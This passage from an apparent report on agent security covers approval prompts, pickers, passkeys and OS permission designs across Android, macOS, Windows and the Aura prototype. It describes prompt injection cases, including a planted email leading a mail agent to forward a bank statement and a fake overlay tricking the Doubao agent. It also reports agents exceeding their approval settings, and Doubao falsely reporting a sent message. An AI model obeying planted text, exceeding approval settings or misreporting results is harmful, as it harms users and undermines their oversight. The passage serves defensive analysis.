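| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
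| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The group that decided every action blocked 59.6% of these requests, far better than the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw 18 plain descriptions, more than a third of them outside the task, while the testers had to spot one bad command among many ordinary ones. Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes, because a traveller might want $12 insurance they hadn't thought to ask for. That explanation is less convincing for the third of participants who let the agent read their private messages.

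### Granting access by choosing the item

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) argues that prompts train people to ignore them. When someone has just pressed a button to take a picture, a dialog asking whether the app may use the camera seems pointless. The paper proposes that the system treat the button press itself as permission. An app would include a camera button that belongs to the system, and tapping it would give the app one photo. The app could not keep the permission and use the camera later.

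System pickers apply the same idea to files and photos, and Android's contacts picker applies it to contacts. The app shows a button for choosing content, the system displays what is available in other apps, and the app receives only the item the user selects.

This works only if the user makes the tap and can see what they are tapping. In the researchers' design, the kernel prevents an app from drawing over the system's button and activates the button only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. The kernel also accepts input only from physical devices such as the touchscreen. An agent that can simulate touches would break the last condition, since it could open the picker and choose for itself.

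Many agent tasks would suit a picker, because someone who wants a contract summarised, a photo edited or a letter answered already knows which item the agent needs. In the earlier mail example, the user could pick the colleague's message proposing Thursday at ten, and the stranger's message would never enter the context. The user could also choose a recipient from a contacts picker, and the runtime could then let the agent write only to that person.

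A picker is little help when finding the item is the task. A user who asks the agent to find last year's plumbing invoice would have to find it themselves before they could select it. A picker also helps little if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another document, or if it works overnight. Roesner and colleagues would let users schedule some access in advance, such as for an app that sends a monthly rent reminder. They found that only 5% of the popular Android apps they studied needed permanent access, but an agent that manages an inbox would need it from the first day.

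A picker also does not control what happens after the agent has read the item. The contract the user selects may contain a planted instruction.

### Making an approval harder to fake

The system can display its dialog where the agent cannot see or press it. Kodathala and colleagues compared a trusted dialog on the agent's own computer with one on the user's phone, and the phone gave no measurable extra protection against their attacks. But they never let the attacker control the computer's display, which is when a second device should matter most. Android's Protected Confirmation goes further than either dialog by using a physical button and separate secure hardware.

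Hiding a dialog from software can also hide it from people who rely on software to read the screen. *Broken Access* (2026) reports that screen readers already fail to convey some prompts when people log in with a security key. An exception for screen readers, like the one in Android 14, is hard to apply if the agent is also the user's screen reader.

Biometric confirmation is good evidence that a person is present. Services increasingly use passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that a phone typically unlocks with a fingerprint or a face. For example, Google Ads asks for a passkey before certain sensitive changes, according to Google's *Use a passkey to complete sensitive actions*. An agent that has read every message on the phone still cannot supply a fingerprint. However, the device signs a request without displaying what it is signing, so the user depends on what the page shows and can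 approve a payment they have misunderstood with a genuine fingerprint.

European payment rules tie the user's approval to a specific transaction. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes. The Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for purchases by agents, has a similar safeguard, which rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to alter a signed payment. But the protocol's sample approval card showed a name chosen by the merchant, while the signature covered an identifier that the user didn't see, so two merchants could look the same to the user.

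Recipient and amount are enough for most payments but not for other actions. In simulations using the AgentDojo benchmark, 20% of attacks got through when the approval card showed only those two details, compared with 6% when it showed every detail, because an email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient. The agent's explanation can undo the benefit of a full card. A simulated approver who believed the explanation was fooled in 54% of cases, with or without the full card. That fell to 5% once the researchers removed the explanation. The 15 language models were barely affected by the explanation, so it is uncertain whether real users resemble them or the simulated approver.

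Another option is to leave the payment to the user. According to heise online's *Gemini for Android becomes agentic*, Gemini can fill a basket in a delivery app but hands the order back to the user to review and pay for. This is simple and works with shops that haven't adopted any new standard.

The table compares these options by the two parts of the test.

| Form of approval | Can a hijacked agent produce it? | Does it cover the exact action? |
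|---|---|---|
| A "yes" in the agent's chat | Yes | No |
| One-time code by text message | Yes, if it can read messages | Usually not |
| Fingerprint or passkey alone | No, if the key is out of its reach | No |
| System dialog the agent cannot press | No | Only if the system writes the description |
| Signed approval of recipient and amount | No, if the key is out of its reach | Yes for payments, only partly for messages |
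| User pays at the checkout | No, if only the user can pay | Yes, but only for purchases |

For purchases, the best of these options at present is for the user to pay at the checkout, so that the agent makes no payment. Emails and deletions have no checkout, so they need a confirmation dialog that the agent cannot operate, with a description the system generates from the actual tool call.

### How often to ask

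Anthropic has responded to careless approval by asking users to approve far fewer actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes approval decisions in the user's place. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans since August 2026. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and performed no worse as sessions grew longer.

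Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Still, there is strong evidence that a model spots dangerous commands better than a tired developer does.

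The case for asking about every consequential act is that a model's idea of what is safe may not match the user's. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and a model's review that they could neither inspect nor adjust. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval", and later said it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to approve or deny actions, and it opened Gmail freely.

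An attacker can also learn to exploit a reviewing model's mistakes. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode still missed 7% of attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. These attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so it should miss a smaller share in ordinary use.

Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts do not automatically make people more careful. The model cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten while still sending all seven unrequested actions to people for approval, yet people blocked slightly fewer of those seven (53.9% instead of 59.6%). But 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Neither experiment followed people who see two prompts a day for several months, which is the situation supporters of fewer approvals have in mind.

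Rules set in advance could also reduce the number of prompts, but Yan's participants mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of overreach, the least of the three groups. Every action that read private data was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything the user had requested, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

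Approval prompts also need a limit, because a hijacked agent can keep asking until the user gives in. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the runtimes they could test for this limited the number of requests within a run. Even with limits, repeated requests succeeded against their simulated approver in 45% to 60% of trials.

The two positions are closer in practice than they first appear. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all of their own code but reviews each step when the work affects other teams. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who decides which actions are consequential. Ordinary code can require approval for a short list of actions, such as payments, messages to new recipients and deletions without a backup. It will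 sometimes ask unnecessarily, but text in the agent's context cannot make it skip the question. A model can review everything else, and a few actions should stay blocked even if the user approves them.

With such a list, the mail agent would have to stop before forwarding the bank statement, and the user would see an unfamiliar address and the name of the attachment. A user who had asked only for a calendar entry would have good reason to refuse, especially if this was the first prompt of the day. A prompt would not expose the false interview summary, though, because it can show the user the text but not whether it is true.

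## How Android, Windows and macOS are making room for agents

Only software outside an agent's control can show a confirmation prompt that the agent cannot press, and on most devices that software is the operating system. The operating system is also better placed than any app to detect whether a tap or request came from the user or an agent. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all started to adapt their systems for agents. Android treats an approved agent as a privileged caller of other apps, macOS treats it as another program requesting broad access, and Microsoft has experimented with giving it a separate user account on Windows.

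### Functions that Android apps offer

With AppFunctions, an Android app declares what agents may ask it to do. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes these functions as the mobile equivalent of MCP tools. A task app might declare a function that creates a reminder from a title, a time and a place. The developer's software generates a list of the app's functions, and Android 16 or later adds them to an index on the phone. When the user asks for a reminder, the agent searches the index, picks the function, fills in the details and asks Android to run it.

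Android checks the call before the app receives it. According to utzcoz, a developer who has analysed Android's source code, the system confirms the caller's identity and checks whether an employer's policy blocks the call. It then checks whether the agent may use the app and whether the function is switched on. The function runs inside the app, so the agent gets a result without opening the app's private directory. If the result is a photo, the app can attach permission to read that one file, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*. The share dialog works in a similar way.

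Agents can use this route only with apps that declare functions, and the developer decides what each function can do. Google's sample code includes a function that searches the user's email and another that creates a calendar event from a title and a start time. An agent with only those two could read the day's mail and add Thursday's meeting to the calendar. The stranger's message might still mislead the model, but the agent could not forward the bank statement, or put the account details in an invitation, because the sample calendar function has no field for guests. The theft would become possible again if the mail app also offered a function for sending email.

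Calling another app's functions requires the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission, which Android grants only to authorised system assistants. A downloaded agent cannot get it by asking the user. This limits the number of callers, but it also gives Google a commercial advantage. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic lack this kind of access to the operating system. Developers who want to serve other agents can run an MCP server on the internet instead.

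Google's documentation calls the permitted agents "trusted, system-privileged applications", whereas the sandbox normally treats apps as untrusted. "Trusted" may be a fair description of the agents' code, which Google or the phone's maker can inspect, but the permission does not make the emails and web pages the agents read any more trustworthy.

An app can tell that an agent is calling because the request arrives through a separate entry point rather than the buttons on the screen. Until now, the app could also see which agent was calling, but from Android 17 the system leaves that information blank. Google already advised developers to treat all callers alike so that functions behave predictably. The change makes it harder for a company to serve one assistant and refuse a competitor's. It also stops a bank from using the caller's identity to block an assistant that has proved easy to mislead,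 although the user can still deny that assistant access to the banking app.

Android keeps a record of these calls for seven days. The fields that utzcoz lists include the agent, the app, the time and whether the user started the interaction or scheduled it. None of the listed fields contains the function's name or the details the agent filled in. A user checking the record after a theft would see that the assistant had used the mail app but not who it had written to, unless the entry's optional link led to a conversation that showed this.

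AppFunctions is still at an early stage. In May 2026, its integration with Gemini was in a private preview with trusted testers, according to an earlier version of Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. By the end of November, developers could apply to join a developer preview. Until a developer publishes a connected app, only testers on the app's list can use it with Gemini.

### An assistant that operates the screen

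Many apps will not have suitable functions for some time, so Google is also building Computer Control, which lets an assistant operate an app through its screen. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes how a session works:

1. An assistant that the phone's maker has preinstalled requests a session and names up to six apps. It needs a privileged permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL.
2. Android shows a dialog that asks whether the assistant may operate those apps.
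3. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background.
4. The assistant takes screenshots of that display and sends it taps, swipes and text.
5. The assistant can return control to the user, for example to confirm a payment, and the user can also take over.

Only one session can run at a time. The assistant uses each app with the data and logins already there.

This access is much narrower than what ByteDance had on the Doubao phone. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the Doubao agent's permissions, which include reading the screen, capturing protected video and sending input to any app. Computer Control has a strict mode in which only the named apps can open on the virtual display. According to utzcoz, Android keeps its own permission screens off that display with or without strict mode, so an assistant confined to the display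 cannot press "Allow" to give itself or another app more access. Android also does not let a session start while the phone is locked.

The user can allow a single session or choose "Always Allow", which lets later sessions start without the permission dialog. The dialog names the apps the assistant will operate but not the actions it can take in them. A user who lets the assistant operate the mail app to find a message therefore also lets it forward messages, so it could send out a bank statement in the same session.

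Developers have much less say over screen automation than over AppFunctions. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says developers are "fully in control" of AppFunctions, but that the preinstalled assistant controls screen automation. The assistant can operate their apps without any changes to them, and Google's guide describes no way to opt out. As on the Doubao phone, automation requires agreement from the platform and the user, but not from the developer.

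As a partial substitute, an app can mark a screen as secure, which blocks screenshots. Zou and colleagues found that this prevented the Doubao agent from seeing the screen. But it also prevents the user from taking a screenshot, and Google's guide does not present it as a way to refuse Computer Control.

Android creates the virtual touchscreen that produces the assistant's taps, so it can distinguish them from the user's. But Zou and colleagues write that existing phone systems give an agent no cryptographic way to identify itself to an app, so the app can't tell the agent's input from a person's. Google's guide mentions no such method for Computer Control. A bank that objected to the Doubao phone on these grounds would have much the same objection to a preinstalled assistant from Samsung or Google.

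Running the app on a second display also lets an attacker deceive the agent where the user may not see it. Zou and colleagues installed a malicious app on a Doubao phone and gave it accessibility access and permission to draw over other apps. When the agent opened Gmail on its virtual display, the malicious app covered the screen with a false message about a slow network and a "Refresh" button, which the agent pressed. The message appeared only on the agent's display, so a person using Gmail on the phone's main screen would not have seen it. The researchers did not test Google's framework, which may block this attack. But the user of any such system has to watch the second display to see what the agent sees.

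Google provides a live view of the session. In *The Intelligent OS*, which announced the framework, McCullough (2026) also says that Gemini is designed to alert users before sensitive steps such as a purchase. McCullough attributes this alert to Gemini, so it probably depends on Gemini recognising that a step is sensitive. A prompt that Android itself showed before every payment would not depend on Gemini's judgement, but Android would first have to identify which button in a shopping app makes the payment.

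The first preview, in February 2026, covered the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, with selected food delivery, grocery and ride apps in the United States and Korea. McCullough said Google hoped to reach more users and manufacturers with Android 17. As of August, Google's documentation still listed Computer Control as an upcoming feature.

### App Intents on the iPhone

Apple's nearest equivalent to AppFunctions is App Intents, a framework it introduced with iOS 16 in 2022. Developers use it to declare actions that Siri, the search screen and the Shortcuts app can run. Developers can require the user to unlock the phone first, or to confirm the action before it takes effect. As with AppFunctions, the framework exposes only the actions that the developer has declared.

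The framework was designed for Apple's own software to call, so a downloaded agent could not directly run another company's intents. Users could build a shortcut that passed data between the two apps, but they had to choose the steps in advance. Apple has also long prevented downloaded apps from reading or tapping other apps' screens, even for accessibility. As a result, banking trojans could not exploit an accessibility service as they do on Android, but independent developers also could not build a general phone agent.

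### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Many of the agents that Mac users run are ordinary programs from outside the App Store, which do not have to use Apple's app sandbox. These programs still need the user's permission to open folders such as Documents and Downloads, control other programs, or use the accessibility features.

Full Disk Access removes many of these restrictions at once. Apple warns that it can expose files, mail, messages and browsing history (Levytam, 2026, *Apple to Require More Explicit Action for Full Disk Access on Mac*). According to Apple's security guide, even before the latest changes, users had to add a program themselves in System Settings. An agent that needs only one folder of invoices can still gain access to years of private correspondence if its instructions tell the user to turn on this one setting.

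On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that granting Full Disk Access would soon take "very explicit user action", citing the dangers of AI agents. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, agrees about those dangers but rejects Apple's statement that the permission exists for backup apps. Only a handful of the programs with Full Disk Access on Voorhees's MacBook make backups. The others include launchers, a news reader and a Madden NFL game. Voorhees offers the list as evidence that useful software depends on the permission, but it is also evidence that people grant it readily.

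Apple released the new controls for testing on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* (Dent, 2026) presents them as a restriction on agents, though they affect other programs too. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), the default button is now "Choose Folders". A user who wants to give a program full access must click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately, turn on the access, enter a password and confirm once more. The settings then show a permanent warning beside the program.

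The choice of folders probably protects users more than the warnings do. Like a picker, it prevents a misled agent from using this permission to read a protected folder that the user left out, even if the user was careless about the dialogs. The long series of confirmations may annoy people, but they see it only once per program, so it is less likely than frequent prompts to train them to click without reading. In *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) found the result milder than expected.

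Tsai's main criticism is that a program cannot tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has chosen. The developer has to write instructions and hope that the user follows them. Some developers may find it easier to tell users to grant everything, which would defeat the purpose of the change.

Permissions that users granted earlier also remain in force. This matters especially for coding agents, because macOS generally attributes a command-line program's file access to the app that started it. Someone who gave Full Disk Access to Terminal years ago has in effect given it to any agent they start from Terminal. The new dialogs will not appear, because Terminal already has access.

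The same beta changes the permission to control other programs. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" let a program send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any app. macOS 27.3 splits this switch into two categories, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). "Accessibility" is for assistive technology, and "System and App Protection Override" is for automation tools. In the second category, the user can choose which apps a program can control, for example letting an agent operate Mail but not Messages.

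Android 14 draws a similar line but relies on developers' declarations. Apple requires developers to request entitlements from it for the assistive category. This approach is harder to abuse, but an agent that also serves as its user's screen reader belongs in both categories.

Apple has also made it harder for one permission to lead to others. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* explains that macOS 27 moved the database of privacy settings to a location that software with Full Disk Access cannot modify, so a hijacked agent with that access can no longer rewrite its own permissions. According to *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta* on the Apple Developer Forums, the older type of management profile used in companies can no longer grant accessibility access in macOS 27.0, and administrators have to use a newer system of settings.

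With all these changes, macOS can give an agent fewer rights than its user has, but it grants them by folder and by app. An agent allowed to operate Mail to read the morning's messages can also use Mail to send one, so the stranger could still get the bank statement if it was in the mailbox.

### A separate account on Windows

In November 2025, Microsoft began testing a Windows feature that ran each agent under its own standard account instead of the user's. The agent worked in a separate desktop session alongside the user's, which Microsoft called an agent workspace. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

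Of the desktop designs, giving an agent its own Windows account is the closest to Android's practice of giving each app a user ID. Windows already checks the account whenever a program opens a file, so it could block the agent from files that the user can open. Records of file access could also name the agent rather than the user. The agent could click and type in its own session while the user kept working, without their input getting mixed up.

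The preview still let agents work with six of the user's standard folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads, where many people keep nearly everything. Agents could also use programs available to everyone on the computer. Microsoft warned that prompt injection was still possible.

A local account also does not apply to an online mail service. If the user logs in to the service inside the agent's workspace, the agent's requests are made from the user's account, so the separation does not protect the bank statement.

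### Aura, a phone system designed around agents

Google, Apple and Microsoft are adding agents to systems they designed for people and apps. Zou and colleagues instead propose a phone system called Aura, in which agents do not use the screen. A system agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but cannot operate other apps. Each app supplies its own agent, which runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs for its part of the task. The Agent Kernel checks everything that passes between the agents.

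Every agent has a signed identity card that lists the most it may ever do, written S_max. For each step of a task, a language model works out the permissions that the step needs, P_req, and the Agent Kernel requires

P_req ⊆ S_max

A calculator's agent that requests the user's contacts fails this check even if the model has been completely deceived. The card is much like the fixed list of permissions in an Android app, and P_req is a smaller list within it for the current task. A model still chooses P_req, so Aura also has the problem that it is difficult to work out the right permissions from an ordinary request.

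Aura also labels data, much as FIDES does, and treats anything from a web page, another app or the clipboard as tainted. If tainted data would fill in a detail of a critical action, such as a payment or a transfer of data off the phone, the Agent Kernel stops and prompts the user to confirm. The stranger's address comes from an email, so the agent could not send the bank statement there without confirmation. It might need confirmation for the meeting too, because "Thursday at ten" also comes from an email.

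Some of Aura's other layers are weaker. Aura puts markers around untrusted text and instructs the model to treat that text as data, but this method failed all three reference monitor conditions in Li and colleagues' assessment. Aura also uses another language model to judge whether each critical action fits the user's request.

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of the Doubao assistant on 80 tasks from the MobileSafetyBench benchmark, 35 of them routine and 45 high-risk.

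| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks completed | 26 of 35 | 27 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Harmful outcomes on high-risk tasks | 19 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Average time per routine task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

The differences are large, but the comparison is not a fair test of the architecture. Doubao is a commercial product that had to navigate real screens, while Aura ran on a simulated phone with a different model and mock interfaces that the researchers had written for it. Aura's greater speed is therefore unsurprising. The results do make a reasonable case for using functions instead of screenshots. For example, Doubao reported sending a text message from a phone without a SIM card, although the screen showed an error, whereas a function can return a plain failure code.

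Aura's entire security advantage over the two versions of Doubao came from 35 high-risk tasks concerning private information, bias, offensive content and ethics. The other ten high-risk tasks involved prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao had already resisted all ten, so Aura could not have done better on them. In one of the 35 tasks, the user asked the agent to fill in the gaps in a memo about making an illegal chemical. Refusing such a request depends on the model's judgement, which a sandbox does not affect.

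One of the cases shows how hard that judgement can be. The user asked the agent to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note saying the passcode must not appear in the message. Doubao forwarded the memo anyway, while Aura's reviewing model read the note and blocked the message. Blocking it was right, but it meant obeying a sentence in a document, which defences against prompt injection are meant to prevent.

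Zou and colleagues' demonstrations on the Doubao phone are stronger evidence for their design than the benchmark is. The agent opened counterfeit copies of WeChat and Gmail because it recognised apps by their names and icons. When a link in a phishing email failed to open, it copied the address into a browser and tried again. Signed identities and a fixed list of addresses for each app would have prevented both mistakes without relying on the model.

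However, Aura would need every app's developer to build an agent for the app, and a registry to certify all the agents. The registry's operators, who would include phone and operating system makers, could decide which agents people may use. AppFunctions requires less work from developers and already works on some phones, but Google's documentation does not describe labels that follow data from one function to the next. In one of Google's examples, Gemini takes a recipe from an email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. The shopping app receives no sign that the text came from someone other than the user.

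The table sets out how far each design would protect someone whose agent reads a misleading message.

| Design | What it keeps from the app sandbox | What it adds for agents | What a misled agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android AppFunctions (beta) | Private files and the developer's consent | Declared functions, approved callers and separate access for each app | Misuse any function it may call, including one that sends mail |
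| Android Computer Control (preview) | Private files and the user's consent, but not the developer's | A virtual display, a list of up to six apps and a block on permission screens | Almost anything the user could do in the listed apps |
| iOS App Intents (as introduced in 2022) | Private files and the developer's consent | Declared actions, with a login or confirmation if the developer requires it | Misuse an action that needs no confirmation |
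| macOS 27.3 (beta) | The user's consent to each program's access | A choice of folders and apps, and a separate category for assistive technology | Misuse files in the chosen folders, or send mail if it may operate Mail |
| Windows agent accounts (2025 preview) | A separate identity that the system checks | A separate desktop session and limited access to the user's folders | Damage files in shared folders, or misuse any service it is logged in to |
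| Aura (research prototype) | A sandbox for each app's agent | Signed identities, labels on data and confirmation of critical actions | Carry out a false request that the user confirms |
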